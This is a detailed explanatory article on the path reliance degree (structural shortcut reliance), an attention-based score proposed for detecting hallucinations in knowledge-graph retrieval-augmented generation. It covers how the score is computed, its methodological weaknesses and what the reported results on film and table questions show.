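# Attention concentration as a sign of hallucination in language models, and what attention weights can explain

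## Attention weights, retrieved facts and hallucination

A large language model writes text one piece at a time. At each step it computes attention weights, numbers that set how much information it draws from each earlier piece of text. Researchers with access to the model's internals can read these weights while it answers a question. If most of the weight falls on a few pieces of the input, some researchers suspect that the model has taken a shortcut in its reasoning and that its answer is more likely to be a hallucination, meaning a fluent answer that is false or that the supplied text does not support.

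In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) gave models facts about films and measured how much attention went to the shortest chain of facts linking the question to the correct answer. They called this measure the path reliance degree. What it can explain is open to dispute, because researchers have argued for years over whether attention weights show why a model produced its output.

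### What an attention head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, which carry information from one token to another, and then a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

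Inside a head, three learned matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The head takes the query of the current token and computes its dot product with the key of each token so far, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A high score marks a good match. The head scales the scores down and applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the resulting weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. It then adds up the value vectors in those proportions. Jelodar, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Graphs, Large Language Models, and Agents*, give the standard formula:

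Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, one row per token, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

In this example with invented numbers, each word in "Spielberg directed Jaws" is one token, and an attention head processes the third. The query for "Jaws" is (2, 0, 2, 0). Each key has four entries, so the head divides each score by √4 = 2.

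| Token | Key | Query · key | Scaled score | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spielberg | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| directed | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |
| Jaws | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |

The output is 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1) + 0.090 × (1, 1) = (0.755, 0.335), which is mostly the value vector of "Spielberg". The attention mass on a set of tokens is the sum of their weights, so "Spielberg" and "directed" together have a mass of 0.91. Since the weights sum to 1, increasing one token's weight reduces the total weight left for the others. The output also depends on the value vectors, so a token with a large weight and a value vector close to zero would add almost nothing to it.

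Feed-forward networks process each token separately. Li, Han and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, describe them as storing much of what a model learnt in training by connecting common phrases and topics with likely continuations. Certain attention heads copy material forward from the prompt. On this account, a hallucination can arise when learnt associations outweigh the text the model has been given. The distinction is only rough, because heads in later layers also pass along what earlier feed-forward networks have written into the token vectors.

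### Facts from a knowledge graph

A model that answers from training alone has no information from after a fixed date and little on obscure subjects. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses software to find passages relevant to the question and add them to the prompt. Jelodar and colleagues note that ordinary RAG has a weakness, because it supplies the passages separately and leaves the model to infer how facts in different passages relate. GraphRAG instead retrieves material from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as (entity, relation, entity) triples. This makes the relations explicit, but someone has to build and maintain the graph.

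Suppose a user wants to know the birthplace of the director of *Jaws*, and the system retrieves five triples:

1. (Jaws, directed_by, Steven Spielberg) ← shortest path
2. (Steven Spielberg, birthplace, Cincinnati) ← shortest path
3. (Jaws, release_year, 1975)
4. (Jaws, starred_actors, Roy Scheider)
5. (Roy Scheider, birthplace, Orange)

The shortest path runs from *Jaws*, the entity in the question, through Spielberg to the answer, Cincinnati. Marking this path requires knowing the answer beforehand. Triple 5 is mildly misleading because it gives the birthplace of a different person connected to the film.

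The system writes the graph's triples out as lines of text and adds the question. The model then processes one flat sequence of tokens, in which only the repeated name "Steven Spielberg" connects the first triple to the second. Li, Han and colleagues cite several studies in which models made poor use of graph structure presented this way, even when the prompt spelled out the paths. Their own experiment uses prompts of about 20 triples and film questions that, unlike the *Jaws* question, need only one step, so each path is one triple long.

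### Two senses of hallucination

*Deceptive Semantic Shortcuts on Reasoning Chains* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) sorts earlier research on hallucination by whether the output conflicts with the prompt, the model's own earlier text, or established facts about the world. For a system that answers from retrieved triples, conflicts with the prompt and with the world matter most, and an answer can have one without the other. If triple 2 wrongly gives Spielberg's birthplace as Phoenix, a model that answers "Cincinnati" is right about the world but contradicts the text it received, while a model that answers "Phoenix" is faithful to the text but wrong about the world. A detector built to catch one kind of conflict will miss or misjudge the other.

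Experiments need a rule for deciding which answers count as hallucinated, and the rule determines which sense of hallucination they measure. Li, Han and colleagues compare each answer with the dataset's reference answer and accept an exact match or a sufficient overlap of words. The triples in their prompts always include the path to the reference answer, so an answer that fails the comparison has usually also departed from the supplied facts. When the retrieved text is incomplete or mistaken, an answer can fail the comparison even though it is faithful to that text.

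### AUC and effect size

A detector gives each answer a score, with higher scores meaning more suspect. The usual measure of its quality is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. For example, if two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and two sound answers score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a sound one. The detector ranks every pair correctly except 0.4 and 0.6, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

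Effect size describes how far apart two groups are relative to the spread within them. The common version, Cohen's *d*, divides the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation. If hallucinated answers average 0.74 on some score, other answers average 0.73, and the standard deviation in each group is 0.05, then *d* is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small. For two bell-shaped groups of equal spread, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.56. With several thousand answers, a gap this small will easily pass a test of statistical significance, meaning chance alone would rarely produce it, but the score would still be nearly useless for judging any single answer.

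### Why concentrated attention might go with error

Concentrated attention might indicate hallucination because each head has a fixed total weight to distribute. A question may need several facts, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on one of them has little left for the others. If this happens across many heads, the neglected facts barely affect the computation, and the model may fill the gap with something plausible from its learnt associations. Li, Han and colleagues add that attention tends to concentrate on triples that are prominent or resemble common training material, so the model may neglect an unusual fact that the answer depends on.

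Concentrated attention is a sign of possible hallucination only when the answer depends on something outside the tokens that receive most of the attention. If the user had asked for the release year of *Jaws*, triple 3 alone would be enough to answer the question, and concentrating on it would be appropriate.

The belief that models take shortcuts rests largely on their behaviour, and an experiment by Li, Zhou and colleagues was the main inspiration for the path reliance degree. They first asked ChatGPT which person produced *Gardener of Eden* and also appeared in the cast of *J. Edgar*, and it correctly answered Leonardo DiCaprio. It also gave DiCaprio almost every time when the prompt contained only the two titles and the word "actor", which suggests that it did not need to check either condition. When the researchers replaced the title *J. Edgar* with a description that the model had to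 resolve first, ChatGPT answered Adam Sandler, and they guess that "Eden" evoked "Adam".

Their benchmark, EUREQA, does this systematically. The researchers drew chains of up to five entities from DBpedia, a database of facts from Wikipedia, and replaced each name on the chain with a label such as "Actor C". Two statements together identify each hidden entity: a side fact about it and its relation to the next entity. The prompt names only the entity at the far end, so a solver has to start there and work back. The side facts keep their real names, which could lure a model into guessing from them. Each side fact is enough to identify its entity in the easy version, but none is in the hard version. The researchers also dropped any question containing a statement that ChatGPT did not confirm as true when asked directly, so that they would not mistake missing knowledge for bad reasoning.

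On hard five-layer questions, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 61.9% with two worked examples in the prompt and 46.9% without them. Any response that contained the correct name counted as correct. On the easy set, where a single side fact can reveal an entity, GPT-4 scored 81.8% with examples. Two doctoral students averaged 95% on 50 of the hard questions, but they could search DBpedia as they worked. To test whether missing knowledge explained the gap, the researchers gave GPT-4 the DBpedia entries for the names visible in the question, and its score barely changed, at 62.0%. This is decent evidence that recall was not the main limit on GPT-4's score, though the students could also look up names they had worked out along the way and GPT-4 could not.

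It is harder to tell how much of the failure comes from shortcuts. GPT-4's accuracy with examples fell from 76.0% at one layer to 63.7% at two, then stayed between 61% and 64% up to five. If the model were working through the chain and risking an error at each link, accuracy would be expected to keep falling. Accuracy also rose with the similarity between the correct answer and the other names in the question. Both results fit a model that relies on association, but names close to the answer may simply go with famous, well-documented facts, which would also be easier for a model that did follow the chain. In 80% of the 20 wrong GPT-4 answers the researchers read, an intermediate step had produced a plausible but wrong entity, as when "founder of a rocket company" became Elon Musk where the chain required Jeff Bezos.

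The 62% figure is now out of date. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on EUREQA's five-layer questions, and its score for the best of three attempts rose from 0.081 to about 0.21. They gave credit for each hidden entity separately, so these scores aren't comparable with GPT-4's. For stronger systems, the closest evidence comes from related tests. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on questions designed to need two linked look-ups in a document collection, 92.6% on those designed to need three, 76.5% on four and 66.7% on five. The five-look-up figure is based on only 21 trials, and some questions may need fewer look-ups than their designers intended.

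BrowseComp, a set of web-search questions that hide the answer behind indirect clues, is a closer match. The leaderboard site Steel.dev lists a score of 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, citing Anthropic's system card. High scores on this test do not prove that a model followed the clues. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5, without search tools, still got 44.5% of the questions right in at least one of four attempts. When models could search, more than half of their queries started from their own guesses rather than from anything they had retrieved. When the researchers kept the search tool but removed every document supporting the answer, six models averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. Newer models answer far more of these questions, but a good part of their success still starts with a guess from memory.

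None of these experiments measured attention. Li, Zhou and colleagues compared questions with answers and recorded only accuracy, even for Llama-2, whose weights are public. Some researchers have looked inside models for signs of shortcuts, but they measured things other than attention. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes work on whether a model forms an internal representation of the intermediate entity, which in the *Jaws* question would be Spielberg. That representation tended to appear when the model was reasoning through the chain. Whether attention mass tracks shortcuts would have to be tested separately, and the 2023 experiment fits the path reliance degree only loosely. Under the path reliance degree, heavy attention to the chain of facts counts as the shortcut, whereas in EUREQA the shortcut led away from the chain, and a model that kept to the chain got the answer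 right.

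## Computing how much attention falls on the reasoning path

The path reliance degree, which Li and colleagues proposed in December 2025, is a number between −1 and 1 that summarizes the attention of a model's heads while it writes an answer. In a follow-up paper, *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) kept the formula but renamed the measure structural shortcut reliance (SSR). Both names refer to the same path score, the attention mass on the tokens of the shortest path minus the mass on the other counted tokens. The result depends heavily on choices that the formula does not specify.

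### From the graph to the prompt

A program first finds the path. It picks out the names in the question that exactly match an entity in the graph and takes the correct answers from the dataset. From each question entity, it runs a breadth-first search, which visits other entities in order of distance, up to three steps away. The path set contains every triple on a shortest path to a correct answer. A question with several correct answers, such as one about a film's cast, has a separate path to each. This is probably why the 2025 paper gives two to four path triples as typical, even though its questions need only one step.

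The program then trims the graph to 20 triples. It keeps the whole path and fills the remaining places with triples that share an entity with the path. A candidate gets 3 points for containing a path entity, 2 for a question entity and 2 for a correct answer. In the *Jaws* example, where the question asks for the director's birthplace, (Jaws, release_year, 1975) gets 5 points. A triple linking Spielberg to another of his films would get 3. The misleading triple about Roy Scheider's birthplace contains no path entity, so it is not a candidate. A real retrieval system, which has no access to the answer, could easily leave it in.

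Every candidate touches the path by definition, so the 3 points for touching it never separate candidates. In one-step questions, the path contains only question entities and answers, so every candidate scores at least 5 and most tie. The worked example in the 2025 paper also departs from the rule. For a question about the genre of *Titanic*, it gives (Romance, isGenreOf, Notebook) 2 points, although Romance is on the path and the rule gives 5. Anyone repeating the experiment could therefore end up with different prompts. If the graph has too few candidates, the program repeats triples it has already chosen until there are 20.

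Next, the program writes the prompt, putting each triple on a line such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The instructions tell the model to return only the answers, each after the prefix "ans:". After the model's tokenizer splits the prompt, the program marks every token in a path triple's entities and relation as a path token. Tokens are marked by position, so "Jaws" is a path token in triple 1 but not in triple 3 or in the question. The trimming favours triples that share entities with the path, so a prompt may contain a dozen copies of the same name. A head that attends to "Jaws" can attend to any of these copies, and the score rises or falls depending on whether that copy is in a path triple.

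### The formula

While the model writes its answer, the program records the attention weights from each answer token to the tokens before it. For layer *l*, head *h* and answer token *i*, it adds up the weights on the path tokens, S, and the weights on the remaining tokens, written S̄. It subtracts the second sum from the first and averages the differences:

PRD = SSR = 1/(L · H · |A|) × Σ_l Σ_h Σ_i (α_{l,h,i,S} − α_{l,h,i,S̄})

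L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each layer, and |A| the number of answer tokens. Each α is an attention mass. For example, a toy model might have only two heads and write a one-token answer. If one head puts 0.9 of its attention on the path and 0.1 elsewhere, its difference is 0.8. If the other puts 0.3 on the path and 0.7 elsewhere, its difference is −0.4. The path score is the average of the two differences, 0.2.

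The score is 1 if every head puts all its weight on the path and −1 if none puts any there. In the 2026 paper, Li and colleagues assume that S and S̄ together cover the whole input, so the two masses sum to 1. Under that assumption, the score equals 2*m* − 1, where *m* is the average mass on the path, so the subtraction adds no information beyond *m*.

The score also depends on which weights are assigned to an answer token. The model predicts each new token from the final vector of the token before it, so the weights that led to "Cincinnati" belong to the step that processed the end of "ans:". Read literally, the formula takes the weights from the answer token's own position, which the model computes after it has chosen that token. For a one-token answer, the score would then include none of the weights that led to the choice. Some software stores the weights under the token they helped to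 produce, which would avoid the problem, so anyone computing the score needs to check which convention their code follows.

The 2026 paper extends the score to tables by turning each cell into a triple of row entity, column and value. A film table might yield (Jaws, Year, 1975) and (Jaws, Director, Steven Spielberg). The path tokens come from the one or two triples that link an entity or column heading in the question to the cell with the correct answer. For "What year did *Jaws* come out?" that is only the first triple. This works well for simple look-ups. But a question such as "Which of these films came out first?" requires the model to compare a whole column, and the path set would contain only the one or two triples around the answer cell. A model that correctly attended to the whole column would therefore score lower than one that attended only to the answer.

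### Which tokens are counted

The 2025 paper describes S̄ as all the tokens outside the path. A prompt also contains instructions, the question, punctuation and a special first token, and these can take most of the attention. Suppose that an answer token's weights, averaged over all heads, fall as follows:

- first token: 0.60
- question and instructions: 0.15
- path triple: 0.15
- other triples: 0.10

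The same weights produce three different scores, depending on what the program counts.

| Tokens counted | Path mass | Other mass | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input | 0.15 | 0.85 | −0.70 |
| Triples only, weights unchanged | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| Triples only, rescaled to sum to 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.20 |

The first row suggests that the model largely ignored the path, but the last row shows that it favoured the path over the other facts. The whole-input score can also change for reasons unrelated to the facts. If the first token's weight fell to 0.40 and all the others grew in proportion, the whole-input score would rise from −0.70 to −0.55, but the rescaled score would stay at +0.20 because the balance between the triples would not change.

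Li and colleagues report a median path score of 0.727 on 5,000 film questions answered by Llama-2-7B-chat, a small open model released in 2023. If the attention on the path and the attention on everything else counted sum to 1, a score of 0.727 means the path received (1 + 0.727)/2, or about 86%, of the counted attention, and the rest received about 14%.

That is very hard to reconcile with a count over the whole input. Llama-2-7B has attention sinks, tokens that draw heavy attention regardless of their meaning. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) found that in most of the model's layers, the initial tokens receive far more attention than the rest. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) identifies the 1st and 11th tokens as sinks in an example from the chat version. In this experiment, tokens that early in the prompt would belong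 to the instructions, so attention to them would count as falling outside the reasoning path.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, which is newer than Llama-2 but similar in size, about 46% of heads put more than 0.8 of their attention on the first token. If answer tokens behave the same way, the first token takes at least 0.46 × 0.8, or about 0.37, of the average attention. A whole-input path score for that model could then not exceed about 0.26. Llama-2 may behave differently, but the difference would have to be very large for its score to reach 0.727.

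Counting only the triples and rescaling their weights would remove this obstacle, although neither paper's formula does this rescaling. Even then, the median would be surprisingly high. With three path triples out of 20, all equally long, the average path token would have to receive about 36 times as much attention as the average token in the other triples. Alternatively, the program may have marked more tokens as path tokens than the description suggests, for example by including repeated copies of a path triple. The 2026 paper gives an address for its code, and anyone reusing the score should check there which positions enter S and S̄ before comparing a new value with 0.727.

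### The size of the path

A longer path receives more attention simply because it contains more tokens. If attention is spread evenly over 20 triples of equal length, one path triple receives 5% of it and the score is 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.90. With eight path triples, the score is 0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20. The scores differ by 0.70 even though attention is spread evenly in both cases.

This can reverse a comparison between two answers. Suppose one question has a single path triple, which gets 30% of the attention, six times its share of the text, for a score of −0.40. Another has eight path triples, which together get 40% of the attention, exactly their share of the text, for a score of −0.20. The second answer looks more reliant on the path, although attention is concentrated on the path only in the first. Long names have a similar effect because they split into more tokens.

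Dividing the path's attention mass by its share of the counted tokens corrects for this. The result is 6 for the first answer and 1 for the second, where 1 means that attention is proportional to length. However, the ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the share, so an answer with one path triple in 20 can reach 20, while one with eight in 20 can reach only 2.5. It is therefore safer to also limit comparisons to answers whose paths are the same size. A program could also compute the score for randomly chosen sets of triples with the same number of tokens, to show how high the score gets when the set has no special connection to the answer.

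Path size could even link high path scores to hallucination where no shortcut exists. For example, a model might correctly name one of a film's eight listed actors. The word-overlap test of Li and colleagues requires an F1 score of at least 0.3, where F1 combines the fraction of the model's words that are correct with the fraction of the reference words that the model gave. If the program treats the eight names as one reference and the names are equally long, this answer gets an F1 of about 0.22 and counts as a hallucination, though it is true. Its path score is also high, because the path has eight triples. The problem disappears if the program compares the answer with each name separately. The papers' general description of the matching does not make clear which method the program uses.

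An appendix to the 2026 paper contains four control analyses. Two repeat the comparison on newer models (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) and on questions that need three or more steps, and report a difference in the same direction. The other two relate more directly to how the score is built.

In one test, Li and colleagues shuffled the triples outside the path, kept the path triples in place and recomputed the score. The new scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.881 with the originals, so both ranked the answers in nearly the same order. The order of the surrounding triples therefore matters little. The test cannot show whether the position of the path itself matters, because the path never moved. This gap is important because the program selects the path triples first and may also print them first. If it does, a model that attends more to the start of a list would get a high path score on every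 question. Moving the path triples to random places in the list would show whether their position affects the score.

The other analysis changed the path set, comparing the shortest-path triples with a larger set that also included neighbouring facts. Wrong answers still had higher scores on average, and the AUC averaged 0.562 over the two versions, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The paper concludes that the score does not depend on one particular definition of the path. But its theory treats the neighbouring facts as context that a careful model should use to check its answer, so moving them to the shortcut side of the subtraction should weaken the signal. If it does not, either the added facts drew little attention or the signal was never specific to the shortest path. Neither analysis divides by token share or compares questions with equally long paths, so the effect of size is still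 unknown.

### Dependence on the correct answer

The program needs the correct answer to find the path. In normal use nobody has that answer, and a user who did would not need an attention score to check the model's reply. Li and colleagues describe their detector as requiring no labelled answers, but both the path score and the trimming that decides which facts the model sees require them. As published, the score is a research tool for questions with known answers.

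An obvious substitute is the path to the model's own answer. After the model replies, a program looks for that answer in the graph and searches for the shortest path back to the question. This measures something different. Suppose that the *Jaws* prompt contains all five triples from the earlier example, and the model wrongly answers "Orange", Roy Scheider's birthplace. Its attention over the triples, in invented numbers, is as follows:

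| Triple | Attention | On path to Cincinnati | On path to Orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Jaws, directed_by, Steven Spielberg) | 0.10 | yes | no |
| (Steven Spielberg, birthplace, Cincinnati) | 0.10 | yes | no |
| (Jaws, release_year, 1975) | 0.05 | no | no |
| (Jaws, starred_actors, Roy Scheider) | 0.25 | no | yes |
| (Roy Scheider, birthplace, Orange) | 0.50 | no | yes |

The path to the correct answer has a score of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, and the path to the model's answer has a score of 0.75 − 0.25 = +0.50. The model made the typical error of following the wrong chain of facts. The substitute score would be high, but the published score would be low, which is supposed to be a good sign.

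When the model gives the single correct answer, the two paths are identical and have the same score. They differ only when the model is wrong, which is the case a detector has to catch. Results obtained with the correct path therefore do not apply to the substitute path, and researchers would have to test it separately on questions with known answers. The substitute also fails when the reply matches no entity in the graph or when no path leads to it. That failure is useful, because an answer unconnected to the supplied facts may well have come from the model's memory. A program should record it as a separate result and not force it into the score.

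Some retrieval systems offer other substitutes because they rank paths before the model answers. *PAGE-RAG* (2026) scores each candidate path without needing the answer. The score adds up the relevance of the path's links, rewards coherence between neighbouring sentences and subtracts a penalty for length. A link's relevance is estimated as the number of distinct words shared by the question and the text behind the link, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The top-ranked path could replace the shortest one, but PAGE-RAG's paths run through sentences, so the program would have to mark sentence tokens instead of triples.

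PathRAG, another such system, retrieves paths between the main entities it identifies. *TRIAGE* (2026), which compares several graph-based systems, notes that the number of possible paths grows explosively in a dense graph, and that a single chain can miss answers that depend on a wider set of facts. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) likewise builds its retrieval around shortest paths. Path-based retrieval also makes the path score harder to interpret, because a prompt made up almost entirely of path triples leaves few other facts to compare them with. The ranking can also favour a wrong path, such as the chain through Roy Scheider, and low attention to that path would then be a good sign.

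### Averaging over heads and answer tokens

The path score would give each of Llama 3.1 8B's 1,024 attention heads the same influence, even though heads do very different jobs. *Surgery* (2026) shows, for example, that in Llama-3-8B-Instruct the first head of the last layer gives an attention sink a large weight, while the first head of the first layer gives it little. Suppose only ten heads copy the answer from the supplied facts. If all ten moved their entire attention from the path to other tokens, each head's difference would fall from 1 to −1, but the average over 1,024 heads would fall by only about 0.02. In the film experiment, the high-scoring and low-scoring halves of the answers differ by about 0.05 on average, so a drop of 0.02 could easily be indistinguishable from ordinary variation, even if the answer had changed completely.

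The order of the steps also matters when rescaling. Suppose one head puts 0.50 on the path and 0.10 on other triples, while another puts 0.001 on the path, 0.009 on other triples, and the rest on the first token. Rescaling each head separately and then averaging gives a difference of −0.07 between the path's share and the other triples' share, because the second head's tiny weights count as much as the first head's large ones. Adding the weights across heads before rescaling gives +0.64, which reflects how much attention the triples received in total.

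Some hallucination detectors keep the heads separate and select the useful ones. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) computes a related attention measure for every head and compares its distribution for true and false answers in the training data. Dropping the heads that poorly separated true answers from false ones reduced the detector's inputs without hurting its performance. *AggTruth* (2025), a detector that tracks attention to the supplied text, reports that selecting heads improved performance overall. Neither tested the path score, but both results suggest that an equal average over all heads is a poor default. Selecting heads requires labelled answers. Researchers also have to evaluate the chosen heads on new questions, because some of a thousand candidates will appear to work by chance.

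Averaging over answer tokens hides similar differences. Once a model has written "Spiel", the next piece of the name is nearly certain, and the model may get it by attending to the piece it just wrote. A long name therefore adds several easy steps to the average and reduces the weight of the step where the model chose between Spielberg and someone else. Reporting the first token of each answer separately would keep that step visible.

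### Access to the weights

Computing any of these scores requires the attention weights of the model's individual heads. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return text and sometimes token probabilities, but not these weights. Someone using such a service could run the same prompt through an open model, but the scores would describe the open model's attention.

Attention weights can be hard to obtain even from open models. The fastest attention programs, such as FlashAttention, process the text in small blocks in on-chip memory and never store the full table of weights. *AggTruth* lists this as a limitation of its method, along with attention patterns that restrict which tokens a head can reach. In the widely used Transformers library, the attn_implementation setting selects the attention program, as Hugging Face's *Attention backends* explains. Choosing the slower "eager"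 program makes the weights available.

Storing all the attention weights becomes impractical for long texts. For a text of 600 tokens, 1,024 heads produce about 370 million weights, or 0.7 gigabytes at two bytes each. For 10,000 tokens, the total is about 200 gigabytes. The path score needs only the weights from the answer tokens, which for a five-token answer take up about 6 megabytes in the shorter text and 100 megabytes in the longer one. A program can therefore process the prompt with the fast code, then switch to the slower code for the answer and keep only the answer's weights. It can also generate the whole answer with the fast code and later pass the finished text through the model again, so that it scores only the answers someone wants to examine.

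## What the path score shows about right and wrong answers

In every dataset that Li and colleagues tested, hallucinated answers had a higher average path score than truthful ones. For questions that need only one fact, the gap is tiny, and when the same answers are split at the median score, the higher-scoring half has a lower rate of hallucination. For questions that need two facts, the gap is large, but it could have causes other than shortcuts.

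### One-hop questions

The main test used MetaQA, a collection of questions about films. The questions are grouped by hops, the number of links in the graph between the question's entity and the answer. "Who directed *Jaws*?" takes one hop, and asking which other films that director made takes two. *Variational Reasoning for Question Answering with Knowledge Graph* (2017) introduced MetaQA. It took the one-hop questions from an older collection, WikiMovies, and added 21 types of two-hop question and 15 types of three-hop question.

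Li and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat 5,000 of the one-hop questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it had neither an exact match nor an F1 of at least 0.3. The facts came from pieces of the film graph that *Improving Multi-hop Knowledge Base Question Answering by Learning Intermediate Supervision Signals* (2021) had already prepared for each question. These pieces averaged 488 entities, and those for the one-hop questions always contained at least one correct answer. Trimming never removed the path to the answer, so a failed search cannot explain the errors.

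Hallucinated answers had slightly higher path scores on average than truthful ones. The difference is statistically significant (t = −3.31, p ≈ 0.0009) but small, with an effect size of −0.18. Both t and the effect size are negative because the comparison subtracts the hallucinated average from the truthful one. The correlation between the path score and being truthful is −0.047, so the score accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in whether answers are right (0.047² ≈ 0.0022).

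The higher-scoring half of the answers averages about 0.75 and the lower-scoring half about 0.70. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, then their standard deviation is about 0.03. At that spread, an effect size of 0.18 means that the average scores of hallucinated and truthful answers differ by about 0.006 on a scale from −1 to 1. If path and non-path attention sum to 1, the path received only about 0.3 percentage points more of the counted attention in the average hallucinated answer than in the average truthful one.

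A second measure, the semantic alignment score (SAS), did better. It uses the model's internal vectors instead of its attention weights. Each answer token gets a score equal to the highest cosine similarity (closeness in direction) between its vector in a layer near the end of the model and the vectors for the supplied triples. SAS is the average of these scores over the answer. Truthful answers had higher SAS values, with an effect size of 0.60. The correlation between SAS and truthfulness was 0.15, so SAS accounted for about 2% of the variation in truthfulness.

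Part of that advantage may come from how SAS works. The triples used for comparison always include the path to the correct answer, so a correct answer of "Steven Spielberg" is compared with a triple containing that name. A wrong name has no such triple unless it appears in one of the neighbouring facts. SAS may therefore partly measure whether the answer resembles the correct one, which is close to what the hallucination label measures.

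### Splitting the answers into four groups

Li and colleagues also split the answers into four groups at the median path score (0.727) and the median SAS (0.374). They later repeated this on two-hop questions and on 2,000 questions about tables from the WikiTableQuestions collection. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated answers in each group.

| Path score | SAS | One-hop | Two-hop | Tables |
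|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

On one-hop questions, answers with high path scores and low SAS were wrong half as often as answers that scored low on both. This suggests that heavy reliance on the path isn't the main danger, because if it were, the first group should have been wrong most often.

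If the four groups are equally large, the half of the answers with low path scores has an error rate of (5.0 + 22.2)/2 = 13.6%, and the half with high path scores has an error rate of (9.5 + 10.9)/2 = 10.2%. Someone who distrusted every answer above the median path score would then reject the more reliable half.

The groups are probably not quite equal in size. The two scores have a correlation of −0.26, so answers that are high on one score and low on the other should be more common than answers that are high or low on both. If both scores are bell-shaped, each of the two mixed groups holds about 29% of the answers, and each of the other two holds about 21%. With these group sizes, the error rates are 12.2% for low path scores and 10.3% for high ones, so the conclusion still holds.

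Averages and median splits can disagree because an average depends on how extreme the scores are. A few hallucinated answers with very high path scores would raise the hallucinated average even if most hallucinated answers fell below the median. This could have happened here, because the version of Li and colleagues' paper presented at the ACL conference in July 2026 plots path scores on an axis from 0.65 to 0.90, and the median of 0.727 is much nearer the bottom.

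The published figures are also not quite consistent. The t value and effect size for the path score imply about 360 hallucinated answers out of 5,000, or 7%, and the figures for SAS imply nearly the same. The four-way split implies about 11%, and at least about 8% however the answers divide at the two medians. Li and colleagues may have used a different formula for the effect size or a different set of labels. At an error rate of 11%, the effect size for the path score would be about 0.15, which is still small.

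Whether answers with high path scores are wrong more or less often seems to depend on SAS. When SAS was high, answers with high path scores were wrong about twice as often as those with low ones (9.5% against 5.0%). When SAS was low, they were wrong about half as often (10.9% against 22.2%). Li and colleagues conclude that when a model doesn't absorb the facts, spreading attention broadly is worse than focusing on the path.

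The worst group's attention was only slightly broader than that of the group with high path scores and low SAS, though. Their average path scores were 0.707 and 0.754. If the two masses sum to 1, the worst group gave the path 85% of the counted attention, and the other group gave it 88%. A simpler explanation is that some answers in the worst group missed the relevant fact slightly more often, which would lower both the path score and the accuracy. The experiment can't show which explanation is right.

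### Longer chains, newer models and tables

On two-hop questions, high path scores went with far more error. With equal groups, about 45% of the answers in the high-scoring half were hallucinated, compared with 17% in the low-scoring half. The average path scores also differ much more than in the one-hop test, as the figures from Li and colleagues show:

| Questions | Hallucinated | Truthful | Difference |
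|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop films | 0.793 | 0.701 | 0.092 |
| Three-hop films | 0.734 | 0.642 | 0.092 |
| ComplexWebQuestions | 0.595 | 0.523 | 0.071 |
| Tables | 0.563 | 0.493 | 0.070 |

For two-hop questions, the path score's t value is −8.60, and the spread of the group averages suggests an effect size of about 0.9. SAS separated right from wrong answers less well, with a t value of 6.28 and error rates of about 36% in its low-scoring half and 26% in its high-scoring half. The 2026 paper concludes that SAS is the steadier signal across tasks, which may be right, but the path score was stronger on two-hop questions. This result is the best evidence for the path score, though it seems to rest on a fairly small sample of roughly 400 questions, judging by the averages, their spread and the t values.

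The reference answers in these harder sets are also unreliable. In *Querying Knowledge via Multi-Hop English Questions*, Gao, Fodor and Kifer (2019) built a system that translates MetaQA questions into logical queries, and compared its results with the supplied answers. They concluded that about 21% of the two-hop test questions and 56% of the three-hop ones had wrong reference answers, after checking about half of the less obvious cases by hand. Most errors arose because different films share a title. For example, MetaQA includes three films called *Jane Eyre*, so the reference answer to a question about an actor's co-stars in one may list the casts of all three.

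Gao and colleagues examined the training and test questions, and the path score study used the development questions, but the same procedure produced all of them. The effect on the hallucination labels is hard to predict. If the triples identify films only by title, a model given those triples can't distinguish the three *Jane Eyres* either, and it may reproduce the mistaken reference answer. If a model instead gives the correct cast from its training data, that answer could be labeled a hallucination.

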